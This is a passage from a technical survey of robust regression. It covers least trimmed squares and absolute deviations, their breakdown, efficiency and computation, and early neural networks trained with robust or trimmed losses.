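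The two limits are equal when h is about (n + p)/2. Rousseeuw's choice, h = ⌊n/2⌋ + ⌊(p + 1)/2⌋, attains his upper bound on the breakdown point of regression-equivariant estimators. With 50 observations it gives h = 26 for two coefficients and h = 35 for twenty. The breakdown point falls quickly as h increases beyond this choice. For a line fitted to 100 points, it is 50% at h = 51, 26% at h = 75 and 11% at h = 90.

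### A line through ten points

Suppose a sensor measures y with a small random error, and the true relationship is y = x. At x = 1 to 7, the readings are 1.2, 1.9, 2.8, 4.3, 4.9, 6.2 and 6.7. Then the sensor fails and returns 0 at x = 8, 9 and 10.

Least squares gives a slope of −0.18. Huber's method does worse, with a slope of −0.38, even with a threshold of 0.3, close to 1.345 standard deviations of the good errors. It clips the residuals of eight of the ten observations at that solution, including six good ones. With such a small threshold, it is nearly a least absolute deviations fit, and we saw that three bad responses at these positions can break that fit.

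The table gives the exact LTS and LTA fits for each h.

| h | LTS slope | Bad readings kept by LTS | LTA slope | Bad readings kept by LTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.18 | 3 | −0.40 | 3 |
| 9 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.40 | 3 |
| 8 | −0.30 | 3 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.00 | 3 |

Both methods work well for h between 4 and 7. Rousseeuw's formula gives h = 6.

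Setting h to 8, one too high, reverses the sign of the slope. LTS then has to keep at least one of the three bad readings, and it keeps all three and discards the good readings at x = 6 and 7. If it kept the seven good readings and one zero, the sum of squared residuals would be 36.6, because the zero lies almost 8 units below the good line. A falling line that spreads its errors over several observations reduces the sum to 19.5.

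LTA still chooses the rising line at h = 8 because it does not square the large residual. The sum of the eight smallest absolute residuals is 8.9 for the rising line and 9.4 for the falling line. The margin is small and disappears at h = 9, but it illustrates Hawkins and Olive's 1999 point that LTA can cover more of the data than LTS when some of the outliers are not at high-leverage positions.

At h = 3, both methods choose the line y = 0 because the three zeros lie exactly on it. At h = 4, the formula gives a breakdown point of 3/10, so three bad readings can break the fit. These three zeros don't, but an opponent who could choose the readings would line them up with one of the good points.

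### The loss of precision on clean data

A trimmed fit discards n − h observations even when nothing is wrong with them. To calculate the cost, we can use a result that Rousseeuw gives: in large samples with normal errors, LTS is as efficient as the M-estimator with

ψ(r) = r if |r| ≤ q, and 0 beyond

Here q is the normal quantile at (1 + h/n)/2, so a share h/n of the errors lie between −q and q. We then compute the two averages in the variance formula from the previous section, V = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])².

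The average of ψ² is the integral of r²φ(r) from −q to q, which equals h/n − 2qφ(q). The average of ψ′ has two parts. Between −q and q the slope of ψ is 1, which contributes h/n. At each end ψ drops from size q to zero, and the two drops together subtract 2qφ(q). The averages are therefore equal, and V is one divided by either of them. Least squares has a variance of 1, so the efficiency of LTS is

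h/n − 2qφ(q)

For LTA, ψ is the sign of the residual up to q and zero beyond. The average of ψ² is h/n. The jump at zero contributes 2φ(0) to the average slope and the two drops subtract 2φ(q), so the efficiency is

4[φ(0) − φ(q)]² / (h/n)

| h/n | q | LTS efficiency | LTA efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 7% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 28% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 1.64 | 56% | 39% |
| 1.00 | no limit | 100% | 64% |

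At h = n/2, LTS needs about 14 times as many clean observations as least squares to reach the same precision. The LTA column is consistent with Hawkins and Olive's statement that LTA's efficiency is "not much below that of LTS" when h is near n/2, but the gap widens as h grows. Their claim about peaked errors also holds. For double exponential errors, the same calculation at h = n/2 gives a variance of 2.0 for LTA and 2.8 for LTS. Least squares also has a variance of 2.0 for these errors, so LTA is as precise as least squares even though it ignores half the data.

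These formulas come from the location problem. In *Robust Regression with High Coverage*, Olive and Hawkins (2003) wrote that nobody had yet extended the large-sample theory of LTS and LTA to regression. They also noted that both estimators fail to converge when the tightest half of the errors is not unique, as with a uniform distribution.

Their simulation can be used to check the efficiencies. It used 100 observations and six coefficients, and measured the average squared error of the coefficients over at least 1,000 runs.

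| Errors | h = 0.5n | h = 0.75n | h = 0.9n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no outliers | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 40% with ten times the standard deviation | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.225 |
| 40% shifted by 5.5 standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.785 | 0.845 |
| 40% shifted by 12 standard deviations | 0.036 | 3.537 | 4.000 |

On clean data, a version of LTS that nearly always kept 99% or 100% of the observations had an error of 0.011. Using that error as an approximation to the least squares error gives efficiencies of about 17%, 32% and 60% for the three columns. The half-sample fit's efficiency is above the theoretical 7%, and the other two are close to their theoretical values.

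The two rows with shifted errors show the same effect as the ten-point example on a larger scale. When 40% of the errors are shifted by 12 standard deviations, raising h from 0.5n to 0.75n multiplies the squared error by about 100. Raising h does far less damage when the outliers fall on both sides of the line, because they partly cancel and many are not very large.

The half-sample fit is more precise with 40% outliers than with none, because LTS discards few good observations when outliers make up most of the trimmed half. The 7% figure therefore reflects trimming half the data when there are no outliers to remove. Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2019) developed this idea into a model in which LTS is the maximum-likelihood estimator. In their model, exactly h errors are good, and the other n − h lie outside the range of the good ones. In the location-scale version, LTS is asymptotically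 normal and its error shrinks in proportion to h^(−1/2). The model can allow more than 50% contamination because its outliers cannot fall among the good errors, whereas outliers placed by an adversary could.

Software developers and statisticians responded to the low efficiency by raising h. According to Olive and Hawkins, the statistics package S-Plus raised its default h to 0.9n, while Rousseeuw and Hubert recommended 0.75n in 1999. With h at 0.9n, the estimator can't handle much more than 10% contamination.

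### Recovering the lost efficiency

A better solution is to use the trimmed fit only to identify the outliers, then refit to nearly all the good data. Rousseeuw proposed reweighted least squares for this. We divide the residuals of the robust fit by a robust estimate of their scale, give zero weight to observations whose residuals exceed three or four scale units in absolute value, and run least squares on the rest. On his two examples, this removed exactly the 20 bad points and the four planted outliers. In the ten-point example, reweighting after the LTS fit with h = 6 removes the three zeros and restores the good reading at x = 4, which LTS had dropped.

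Refitting with weights of zero or one converges no faster than the initial fit, as He and Portnoy proved in 1992, so LMS followed by reweighting still has the n^(−1/3) rate. Hawkins and Olive explained in 2002 that the selected data keep the tilt of the initial fit because that fit selects them. The slow rate is another reason to start from LTS. A single step of an M-estimator with a smooth redescending ψ does improve the rate, and Rousseeuw reported that LMS followed by such a step can exceed 95% efficiency.

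Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, combined the two properties in what he called MM-estimation. It has three stages:

1. Compute a first fit with a high breakdown point, such as LTS. It does not need to be efficient.
2. Estimate the scale of the residuals from that fit with an M-estimator of scale.
3. Holding the scale fixed, compute an M-estimate of the coefficients with a redescending ψ, starting from the first fit.

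Yohai proved that the resulting estimator can combine a 50% breakdown point with high efficiency under normal errors. The first stage also supplies the good starting point that a redescending loss such as Tukey's biweight needs. SAS's software manual *The ROBUSTREG Procedure* lists LTS as the default first stage because of its speed and high breakdown value.

Olive and Hawkins instead choose h from the data. They first fit LTS with h near n/2 and count the residuals no larger in absolute value than about six times the median absolute residual. They then refit with the largest of five preset values of h that does not exceed this count. In their simulation, the squared error was 0.011 on clean data and 0.041 with 40% of the errors shifted by 12 standard deviations. With a shift of 5.5 standard deviations it was 0.842, about as bad as LTS with h = 0.9n, because many of the outliers had residuals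 small enough to be counted. Any method that discards only distant observations, including reweighting, can have the same problem with moderate outliers.

Changing the trimmed criterion itself can also raise efficiency. In *The least trimmed differences regression estimator and alternatives*, Stromberg, Hössjer and Hawkins take the difference between every pair of residuals and minimise the sum of the smallest quarter of the squared differences. This keeps the 50% breakdown point and raises the efficiency to 66%.

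### Single corrupted values

LTS keeps or drops whole observations, so it can discard good entries when only one entry in a row is wrong. It can also fail altogether. If each row has 20 inputs and a response, and each entry independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, about 66% of the rows contain at least one bad entry, so clean rows are a minority whatever the value of h.

*Least Trimmed Squares Regression with Missing Values and Cellwise Outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) extended LTS to data in which individual entries are missing or outlying. Its method, cellLTS, first estimates the centre and covariance of the inputs robustly. It flags entries that do not fit these estimates, then replaces flagged and missing entries with predictions from the rest of the row. It then runs LTS on the cleaned inputs with a small penalty on the squared coefficients. Both steps use differences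 between pairs of rows, which are symmetrically distributed even when the data are skewed.

They proved that cellLTS has a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n even when the opponent can corrupt different rows in each column. The penalty simplifies part of the proof because setting all the slopes to zero keeps the objective bounded, so a fit with huge slopes can't be the minimum. They suggest h = 0.75n unless the contamination is massive.

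The main example for CellLTS uses cancer death rates in 3,047 US counties, where some rows list a median age of 400 years or more. Least squares with five inputs estimates that the death rate falls by 0.01 per 100,000 for each extra year of median age. CellLTS estimates a fall of 0.73, and least squares estimates 0.61 once someone removes the impossible ages by hand. CellLTS also cleans the inputs of new observations before making a prediction. Ordinary LTS does not, so a typing error in a new input can distort its prediction even if the coefficients are accurate.

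## Computing a trimmed fit, and its failures at high contamination, 1987 to 2026

The breakdown points in the previous section hold only for the exact LTS and LTA fits, which are hard to find. With 50 observations and h = 26, there are 1.2 × 10^14 possible subsets for LTS. A computer that fitted a million subsets a second would need almost four years to try them all. With 100 observations and h = 51, there are about 10^29 subsets.

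### The difficulty of the exact problem

Most of these subsets cannot be the answer, because the h observations closest to a line always lie in a band centred on it. Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2012), in *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator*, use this to shorten the search. We can move the edges of the band until three observations lie on them, without changing the subset. One hundred observations contain 161,700 sets of three, each giving at most eight candidate subsets. With p coefficients, the band needs p + 1 observations on its edges, so the number of candidates grows like n^(p+1). The exact algorithms of Mount and colleagues take time proportional to n² for a line and n^(p+1) for three or more coefficients, for both LTS and LTA.

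That is fast for a line but impractical for a model with 20 coefficients, where doubling n would multiply the time by about two million. A much faster method is unlikely to exist. Gómez and Neto (2023), in *Outlier detection in regression*, cite proofs that LTS is NP-hard and also hard to approximate. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and the result applies when the number of coefficients can grow. For a fixed p, Mount and colleagues show that if a standard conjecture in geometry holds, computing LTA exactly takes at least about n^p steps when h is a fixed share of n.

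LTA is somewhat easier to compute in small models because at least one exact LTA fit passes through p of the observations, where p is the number of coefficients, so it is enough to try every set of p observations. With 100 observations, that means 4,950 fits for a line but 1.7 × 10^13 for a model with ten coefficients.

### Concentration steps

The early programs relied on random sampling. They drew p observations, fitted them exactly, computed the trimmed sum over the whole data set and repeated this many times, keeping the best fit. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen, in *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets* (2006), built their FAST-LTS algorithm around a way to improve each trial fit, the concentration step or C-step:

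1. Compute the residuals of all n observations from the current fit.
2. Keep the h observations with the smallest squared residuals.
3. Refit by least squares to those h observations, and go back to step 1.

The trimmed sum never rises. Let H be the subset from step 2. The current fit's trimmed sum is its sum of squares over H, and the refit minimizes this sum, so refitting cannot increase it. If some observations outside H are now closer to the new fit than some inside it, swapping them lowers the sum further. There are finitely many subsets, so the sum must eventually stop falling. The same argument applies to LTA, which uses least absolute deviations in step 3.

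But the procedure stops at any fit that is the least-squares fit to its own h closest observations, and there can be many such fits. Giloni and Padberg (2002), in *Least trimmed squares regression, least median squares regression, and mathematical programming*, showed that LTS amounts to minimising a concave function over a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The corners of this polytope correspond to the subsets of size h, and the function can have a separate local minimum at many of them.

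The trimmed objective has several local minima on the ten sensor readings from the previous section. Seven readings follow y = x and the last three are zero. The table gives the results of C-steps with h = 6 from three starting lines.

| Starting line | Final slope | Final trimmed sum | Bad readings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all ten readings | −0.42 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Through the zeros at x = 8 and 9 | −0.25 | 2.4 | 3 |
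| Through the good readings at x = 1 and 7 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Exact LTS, for comparison | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0 |

The second run stops after one refit. Its line passes close to the three zeros and the readings at x = 1, 2 and 3, and no other reading is close enough to enter the subset. Only the run that starts from good readings ends near the exact fit.

FAST-LTS therefore uses many random starts. It takes a few C-steps from each start, saves the fits with the lowest trimmed sums and runs only those to convergence (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2016, *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator*). Each step takes time proportional to n. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen report that FAST-LTS typically finds the exact fit in small data sets, and is more accurate and orders of magnitude faster than earlier algorithms in larger ones. In *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates*, Salibian-Barrera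 and Yohai applied the idea to another high-breakdown estimator and found that local improvement greatly reduces the number of starts it needs.

### How many random starts

The usual way to choose the number of starts goes back to a 1987 book by Rousseeuw and Leroy. If a share ε of a large data set is bad, a random set of p observations contains no outliers with probability (1 − ε)^p. The chance that at least one of K starts is clean is

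1 − [1 − (1 − ε)^p]^K

Setting this to 99% and solving for K gives

K = log(0.01) / log[1 − (1 − ε)^p]

| Coefficients | 10% outliers | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 41 | 760 |
| 20 | 36 | 398 | 126,000 |
| 50 | 892 | 323,000 | 6 × 10^11 |

Ten coefficients are no trouble even at 40% contamination. Fifty are out of reach.

A clean start can still be poor, because a fit to only p observations fits their noise exactly. Hawkins and Olive showed in 2002 that, when the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients follows p times an F distribution with p and 1 degrees of freedom. We calculate from this that the median distance is 1.7 for two coefficients, 4.5 for ten and 10.4 for fifty. With these inputs, the distance is also the typical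 size of the prediction error. A typical clean start with fifty coefficients therefore has prediction errors of about ten noise standard deviations, so outliers six standard deviations from the true fit do not stand out.

A start that contains outliers can still lead to a good fit. Hawkins and Olive simulated 1,000 observations with 51 coefficients and shifted 400 responses upwards by six standard deviations. When the outliers fell on random observations with normal inputs, the best of 10,000 plain random fits detected 3% of them. The best of 100 starts with C-steps detected 67%, although the chance that any of those starts was free of outliers was about one in two billion. A least-squares fit to the good data alone detected 60%. The table is therefore too pessimistic about outliers that are scattered at random, and more relevant when the outliers share unusual inputs. In three of the simulations,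 the outliers had their own region of the input space and lay almost exactly on a different plane. In two of those three, none of the 100 starts with C-steps led to a fit that detected any outliers.

### The objection to a fixed number of starts

Programs often use a fixed number of starts, such as 500, regardless of the sample size n. Hawkins and Olive proved that the result is then inconsistent, meaning it does not converge to the true coefficients as n grows. Each start uses only p observations, where p is the number of coefficients, so its error does not shrink with more data. Neither C-steps nor reweighting improves the convergence rate. With K starts, the error of the best one falls no faster than K^(−1/p). For ten coefficients, halving that error takes about a thousand times as many starts.

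Drawing only K subsets also lowers the breakdown point. An opponent who knows which subsets the program will draw can corrupt one observation in each, so the breakdown point is at most K/n. With 500 starts and 50,000 observations that is 1%, although the exact fit can have a breakdown point of 50%. Even when the outliers are not chosen to defeat the program, Hawkins and Olive estimate that 500 starts can handle about 24% contamination with 20 coefficients and 11% with 50.

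They also explain that simulations had missed the problem because, on small data sets, random search does nearly as well as trying every possible start. With 100 observations and three coefficients there are 161,700 possible starts, and the best of 3,000 random ones typically ranks about 37th.

Commenting in the same journal issue, Van Aelst et al. (2002) observed that people who propose an algorithm usually concentrate on its speed and performance, but that Hawkins and Olive had examined breakdown value and consistency. Rousseeuw (1993) had already partly addressed breakdown. He acknowledged that resampling can itself break down, and designed a sampling scheme that prevents this with a number of subsets proportional to n, whereas ordinary sampling needs a number proportional to n^p. His scheme still needs more starts as the data set grows.

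Mount and colleagues later proved a result more favourable to using a fixed number of random starts. If the good inputs are well conditioned, which roughly means that they are not nearly collinear and include no extreme leverage points, then a number of starts that does not depend on n will, with high probability, include one whose trimmed sum is within a constant factor of the best. That number is large. For ten coefficients, h = 0.6n and 99% confidence, their formula gives about 3 million starts, compared with 760 in the table. The guarantee covers only the trimmed sum, and Mount and colleagues point out that two fits can have nearly the same sum but very different slopes, for example when the points fill a sphere.

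Hawkins and Olive advised using many more starts, keeping the C-steps, and adding the ordinary least-squares and least absolute deviations fits as starting points. Their new algorithm clusters the observations by their inputs, fits each cluster by least absolute deviations, and then runs C-steps on the whole data set. It found all the outliers in the two simulations where C-steps from random starts had detected none. Torti, Perrotta and colleagues (2011), in *Benchmark Testing of Algorithms for Very Robust Regression*, made LTS programs more efficient by sampling the subsets more carefully. They preferred the forward search, however, which begins with a small subset and adds observations to it.

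### Branch and bound in 2026

The alternative to random starts is to search every subset implicitly and prove that the answer is optimal. Meng and colleagues do this for a penalised version of LTS:

minimise ½ Σ (1 − zᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (λ/2)‖β‖² + μ Σ zᵢ

Each zᵢ is 0 if the fit keeps observation i and 1 if it drops it. Each dropped observation adds μ to the objective, so μ replaces h. The λ term is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. At the optimum, the fit drops an observation when half its squared residual exceeds μ, that is, when its absolute residual exceeds √(2μ).

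Branch and bound splits the problem by deciding whether to keep or trim one observation at a time. For each partial set of decisions, it solves an easier problem, the relaxation, in which the remaining zᵢ can be fractions. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the loss. If this bound is above the loss of a fit already found, the algorithm discards that branch.

A useful bound is hard to get. Gómez and Neto showed that the standard relaxation drops a fraction of every observation, sets all the coefficients to zero and gives a loss of zero, so it rules out nothing. They obtained better bounds by combining each observation's term with part of the ridge penalty. Meng and colleagues added the threshold rule, which requires a kept observation to have a residual of at most √(2μ) and a dropped one to lie at least that far above or below the fit. Each decision then restricts the coefficients to one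 side of a boundary, and many combinations of decisions are impossible. If the algorithm solves every relaxation exactly, the search needs at most about n^(p+1) branches instead of 2^n. Their solver uses approximate relaxations, so it lacks this guarantee, but it examined about as many branches in practice.

The table gives some of its times for reaching a fit provably within 1% of the optimum. The problems with real data use a penalty that drops exactly ten observations, and all the others have ten outliers.

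| Data | Observations | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 20 | 4 seconds |
| Simulated | 5,000 | 20 | 49 seconds |
| Simulated | 5,000 | 50 | 12.5 minutes |
| Real ("radar") | 1,573 | 4 | 24 seconds |
| Real ("education") | 50 | 4 | 2 minutes |
| Real ("galaxy") | 323 | 4 | over 1 hour (15% gap) |
| Real ("pollen") | 3,848 | 4 | over 1 hour (17% gap) |

On the simulated problems with 5,000 observations, no competing method got within 1% in an hour. The solver also finished all seven smaller real data sets but none of the six larger ones. The commercial solver Gurobi, using the same formulation, finished two of those six.

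How hard a problem is depends on its outliers, its noise and the ridge penalty, rather than on its size. The simulated data with 5,000 observations had only ten outliers, or 0.2%, and most outliers in the simulations were enormous. With 2,000 observations and 20 inputs, problems became hard to solve once there were more than 15 outliers, or when the noise was larger. When Meng and colleagues cut the penalty to a tenth of its usual value, the solver finished none of the ten problems within an hour, so ordinary LTS, which has no penalty, is still out of reach at this size. On the real data they used a penalty 20 times the usual one, which is strong enough to shrink coefficients by about a sixth if the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale. These results are an advance for lightly contaminated data, but the timed runs dropped at most 23% of the observations, so they do not make exact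 LTS available at 40% contamination.

Meng and colleagues also compared the solver's fits with those of a heuristic on the 13 real data sets, dropping between 5 and 20 observations. The solver had a lower loss in more than half of the cases. The difference exceeded 1% in just over a tenth of them and was about 30% at most. The heuristic ran its alternating steps only once, starting from the fit to all the data, which is the kind of start that failed on the sensor readings. FAST-LTS with many random starts would presumably have come closer to the solver's losses.

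### When the exact fit is wrong

Even with a perfect algorithm, both LTS and LTA must keep some outliers when there are more than n − h of them. The remedy is a smaller h. The LTS program in PhysioNet's *ECG-Kit 1.0* sets h to about 0.75n by default, which Raymaekers and Rousseeuw call a typical choice. With this default, at least a fifth of the observations the program keeps are outliers at 40% contamination.

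Even with h = n/2, a tight cluster of outliers can cause a large error well below the breakdown point. We can calculate this for the location problem. Suppose 60% of the data are standard normal and the other 40% all sit at a distance c above the centre. LTS has two options:

- It can keep only good observations, namely the middle five sixths of them. The estimate is then correct and the trimmed sum is 0.246n.
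- It can keep the whole cluster and fill the remaining places with the highest sixth of the good observations, which average 1.50. The trimmed sum is then [0.020 + 0.08(c − 1.50)²]n.

The second sum is smaller until c reaches 3.18. Just below that distance LTS puts the centre at 2.84, and just above it the estimate is exactly right. The table gives results of the same calculation for other levels of contamination and for LTA, in standard deviations of the good data. The median's error is given for its worst case, in which the outliers are arbitrarily far away.

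| Contamination | Largest error, median | Largest error, LTS | Largest error, LTA | LTS correct beyond | LTA correct beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Trimming removes distant clusters completely, but a nearby cluster can bias a trimmed fit more than it biases the median. LTA handles nearby clusters worse than LTS, because once the cluster makes up more than half of the kept observations, their median lies on the cluster. Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta point out that resistance to 50% contamination is an asymptotic property, and propose comparing methods with outliers at a range of finite distances.

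In regression, a cluster of outliers with unusual inputs can distort a trimmed fit even when their responses are far from the correct values. In one of Hawkins and Olive's simulations, 600 good observations had a first input between −3 and 3, while 400 outliers had one between 19 and 20 and responses six standard deviations too high. A slope of about 0.3 on that input is enough to fit the cluster, and it adds an error of less than one standard deviation to any good observation. By our calculation, in a large sample the trimmed sum of squares for this wrong fit is about a third of that for the right fit, so exact LTS would return the wrong one. Exact LTA would also return it.

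These fits can also fail at contamination well below 40%. Hawkins and Olive also predicted the heights of 87 men from four body measurements. Five of the records contained entry errors that gave the men heights of less than an inch and heads over five feet long. Five of six standard fits, including an LTS fit with 100,000 random starts, passed close to these records. The sixth, a version of LMS, exposed the errors only because its search had missed a fit with a lower criterion value.

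This problem can't be fixed while keeping the trimmed criterion, because the wrong fit scores better on it. Hawkins and Olive recommend running several methods, including classical ones, and plotting their residuals against each other. A plot of the inputs would also have revealed the head lengths recorded as five feet.

### Lost observations and sudden jumps

A trimmed fit that keeps outliers must reject good observations to make room for them. In the location example with 40% contamination, LTS rejects five sixths of the good data when the cluster is just inside 3.18, and LTA rejects as many when it fits the cluster. Reweighting can restore these observations only if the first fit is roughly right. If the first fit follows the cluster, the good observations have large residuals and reweighting excludes them too.

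The LTS estimate in this example is also unstable. Moving the cluster from 3.1 to 3.2 standard deviations changes the estimate from 2.8 to 0, because two very different fits have nearly equal trimmed sums and a small change in the data determines which sum is smaller. In 1992 Hettmansperger and Sheather warned of this problem in LMS, after finding that a small error in one value of a data set with 16 observations could change the fit drastically.

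Near-ties also make it hard to tell whether a search has found the best fit. Hawkins and Olive used LMS to predict the brain weights of 274 people from head measurements. Five of the people were infants, whose inputs were unusual but who fitted the overall pattern well. From the 62,000th random start to the 966,000th, the best fit found so far treated the infants as outliers. A later start produced a better fit that included them. A different algorithm found two fits that were better still, one with a criterion of 41.8 that included the infants and one with a criterion of 42.5 that made them severe outliers.

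LTS averages over more observations than LMS, so it is less sensitive to any single one, but LTS and LTA can both still switch between distant fits. A smooth redescending M-estimate that starts from the trimmed fit, as in MM-estimation, removes the small jumps that occur when one observation replaces another in the subset. It does not prevent the large jumps, because it starts from whichever fit had the smallest trimmed sum. A practical check is to save the best few distinct fits from the random starts and compare their coefficients. If the coefficients differ substantially while the trimmed sums are almost equal, the data do not determine which group of observations is the good one.

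## The first neural networks trained with robust losses, 1994 to 2013

A trimmed fit is harder to find with a neural network, because even ordinary least squares then has many local minima. The first researchers to train networks robustly changed the loss, as Huber had done, instead of trimming.

That change is easy to make in backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, which uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For one observation, the derivative is ψ(r) times the derivative of the residual with respect to the weight. The choice of loss affects only ψ, so a programmer can replace the squared loss's ψ(r) = r with a bounded function without changing the rest of the code.

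### M-estimation enters backpropagation

Chen and Jain (1994), in *A robust backpropagation learning algorithm for function approximation*, warned that a network, unlike a straight line, can be flexible enough to pass through every training point, including the wrong ones, and may then oscillate badly between them. They used a redescending ψ devised by Hampel, with a scale β. Kordos and Rusiecki (2015), in *Reducing noise impact on MLP training*, explain that residuals larger than β have only a reduced effect on training.

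The most popular robust loss of this period was simpler. Liano (1994), in *A robust approach to supervised learning in neural network*, proposed minimising the mean log squared error, and developed the idea in *Robust error measure for supervised neural network learning with outliers* (1996):

E = (1/n) Σ log(1 + rᵢ²/2)

Its derivative is

ψ(r) = r / (1 + r²/2)

An observation's influence peaks at 0.71 when r = √2, then falls to 0.20 at r = 10 and 0.02 at r = 100. Minimising this loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when the errors have a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Mlotshwa, van Deventer and Bosman (2023) point out in *Cauchy Loss Function* that choosing any loss means implicitly assuming a noise distribution.

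Liano's formula has no scale estimate, so it depends on the units of the response, as Huber's loss does when applied to raw residuals. For example, if the errors of the good observations have a standard deviation of 0.1, an observation's influence on the fit keeps growing until its error reaches 14 standard deviations.

An untrained network also lacks the good starting point that a redescending loss needs. Its weights are random, so a large residual may only mean that the network has not learned yet. Chuang, Su and Hsiao (2000), in *The annealing robust backpropagation (ARBP) learning algorithm*, called this the initialization problem and reduced β during training, so that the loss became stricter once the network had learned enough for its residuals to be informative. Pernía-Espinoza and colleagues (2005), in *TAO-robust backpropagation learning algorithm*, used τ-estimates, which minimise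 a robust measure of the residuals' spread instead of a sum of separate losses. The R package AMORE offers both Liano's loss and the τ version, according to RDocumentation's *error.LMS*.

*Comparing Huber's M-Estimator Function with the Mean Square Error in Backpropagation Networks* (Clark, 2000) was an early test of Huber's loss on classification. Clark corrupted up to 25% of the training records in four data sets, either by changing the label or by setting one input component to four standard deviations. On the diabetes data, with a quarter of the records mislabelled, validation accuracy was 53.0% with Huber's loss and 52.1% with squared error. With an outlying input in a quarter of the records, the figures were 72.9% and 71.7%. Huber's loss gave no consistent gain on the other three data sets.

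Clark suggested that the network's activation functions squash extreme inputs before they do much harm. The residuals were also small. Clark's targets for "yes" and "no" were one unit apart and the threshold in Huber's loss was 0.5, so the loss can at most halve the influence of a mislabelled example if the output stays between the targets. Regression responses are not bounded in this way, so this result is weak evidence about regression.

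### Rusiecki's LTS algorithm

Rusiecki (2007), in *Robust LTS Backpropagation Learning Algorithm*, kept the square and trimmed the sum. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the network by ordinary backpropagation on all the data, to get reasonable starting weights.
2. Choose h, and keep it fixed from then on.
3. Compute all n residuals and sort their squares.
4. Update the weights with a derivative of 2r for each of the h observations with the smallest squared residuals, and zero for the rest.
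5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The algorithm sorts again after each small change to the network, whereas a concentration step would refit the model completely first. An observation can therefore leave the kept set and return many times during training.

The trimmed loss is continuous, but its gradient jumps whenever two observations swap places at the trimming boundary. Rusiecki reported that the derivative was smooth enough in practice, but Servotte and colleagues call gradient training with a hard sort mostly unstable. They replace the sort with a smooth approximation whose parameter moves the loss gradually from LTS towards least squares. Both views may be right, since Rusiecki's networks were tiny and started from weights that ordinary training had already found.

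Rusiecki gave two rules for step 2. LTS1 sets h in advance from the expected share of outliers, which the user has to know. LTS2 uses the residuals at the end of the ordinary training:

h = the number of observations with |rᵢ| < 1.483 × median|r|

The factor 1.483 is the one used for the MAD, so for normal errors the cut-off is almost exactly one standard deviation. Rousseeuw's reweighting cuts at three or four. With a cut-off of one standard deviation, LTS2 drops about 32% of the observations when the data are clean. The formula from the location problem gives LTS an efficiency of only 20% at that h.

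The experiments used a network with one hidden layer of ten sigmoid units. Rusiecki ran each method 100 times on each task and averaged the mean squared error on test points, which lay exactly on the true curve. The "gross errors" come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a parameter of 10, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary noise. The "very large outliers" come from four normal distributions centred on 15, −20, 30 and −12. The table shows the results for a function of one variable.

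| Training data | Ordinary training | Liano's loss | LTS1 | LTS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no noise | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | same as ordinary | 0.0013 |
| 10% gross errors | 0.0398 | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 0.0049 |
| 20% gross errors | 0.0809 | 0.0088 | 0.0056 | 0.0067 |
| 10% very large outliers | 1.7929 | 0.0050 | 0.0632 | 0.0051 |
| 20% very large outliers | 4.0996 | 0.0053 | 0.1454 | 0.0061 |
| 10% gross errors in the input | 0.0140 | 0.0151 | 0.0104 | 0.0112 |
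| 20% gross errors in the input | 0.0180 | 0.0177 | 0.0120 | 0.0149 |

LTS2 and Liano's loss perform almost equally well on the very large outliers. Liano's loss does slightly better on these than on the milder gross errors, which makes sense because it is a redescending loss: an outlier at 15 has a pull of 0.13, while one at 1.4 has the maximum pull of 0.71. On a second task, a two-dimensional spiral with 10% very large outliers, the errors were 24.9 for ordinary training, 1.71 for LTS1, 0.068 for Liano's loss and 0.031 for LTS2. Rusiecki reported only averages, without their spread, so small differences between methods mean little.

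Rusiecki described the method as the first robust learning algorithm to deal with leverage points. The last two rows only mildly support this claim. At 10%, LTS1's error is about a quarter lower than that of ordinary training, but ordinary training was already far less sensitive to bad inputs than to bad responses. Liu had earlier concluded, in *Robust Parameter Estimation and Model Selection for Neural Network Regression*, that ordinary backpropagation is robust to corrupted inputs but not to corrupted responses. In contrast, a single bad input can tilt a fitted straight line.

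### Why the preset share failed

LTS1 has about twelve times the error of LTS2 on data with 10% very large outliers, although it was set to the correct contamination proportion. This is probably because the number of outliers varies between samples. If each observation is an outlier with probability 10%, a sample of 400 contains 40 outliers on average, but more than 40 about 46% of the time. In those samples, a fit that drops exactly 40 observations has to keep about five outliers on average.

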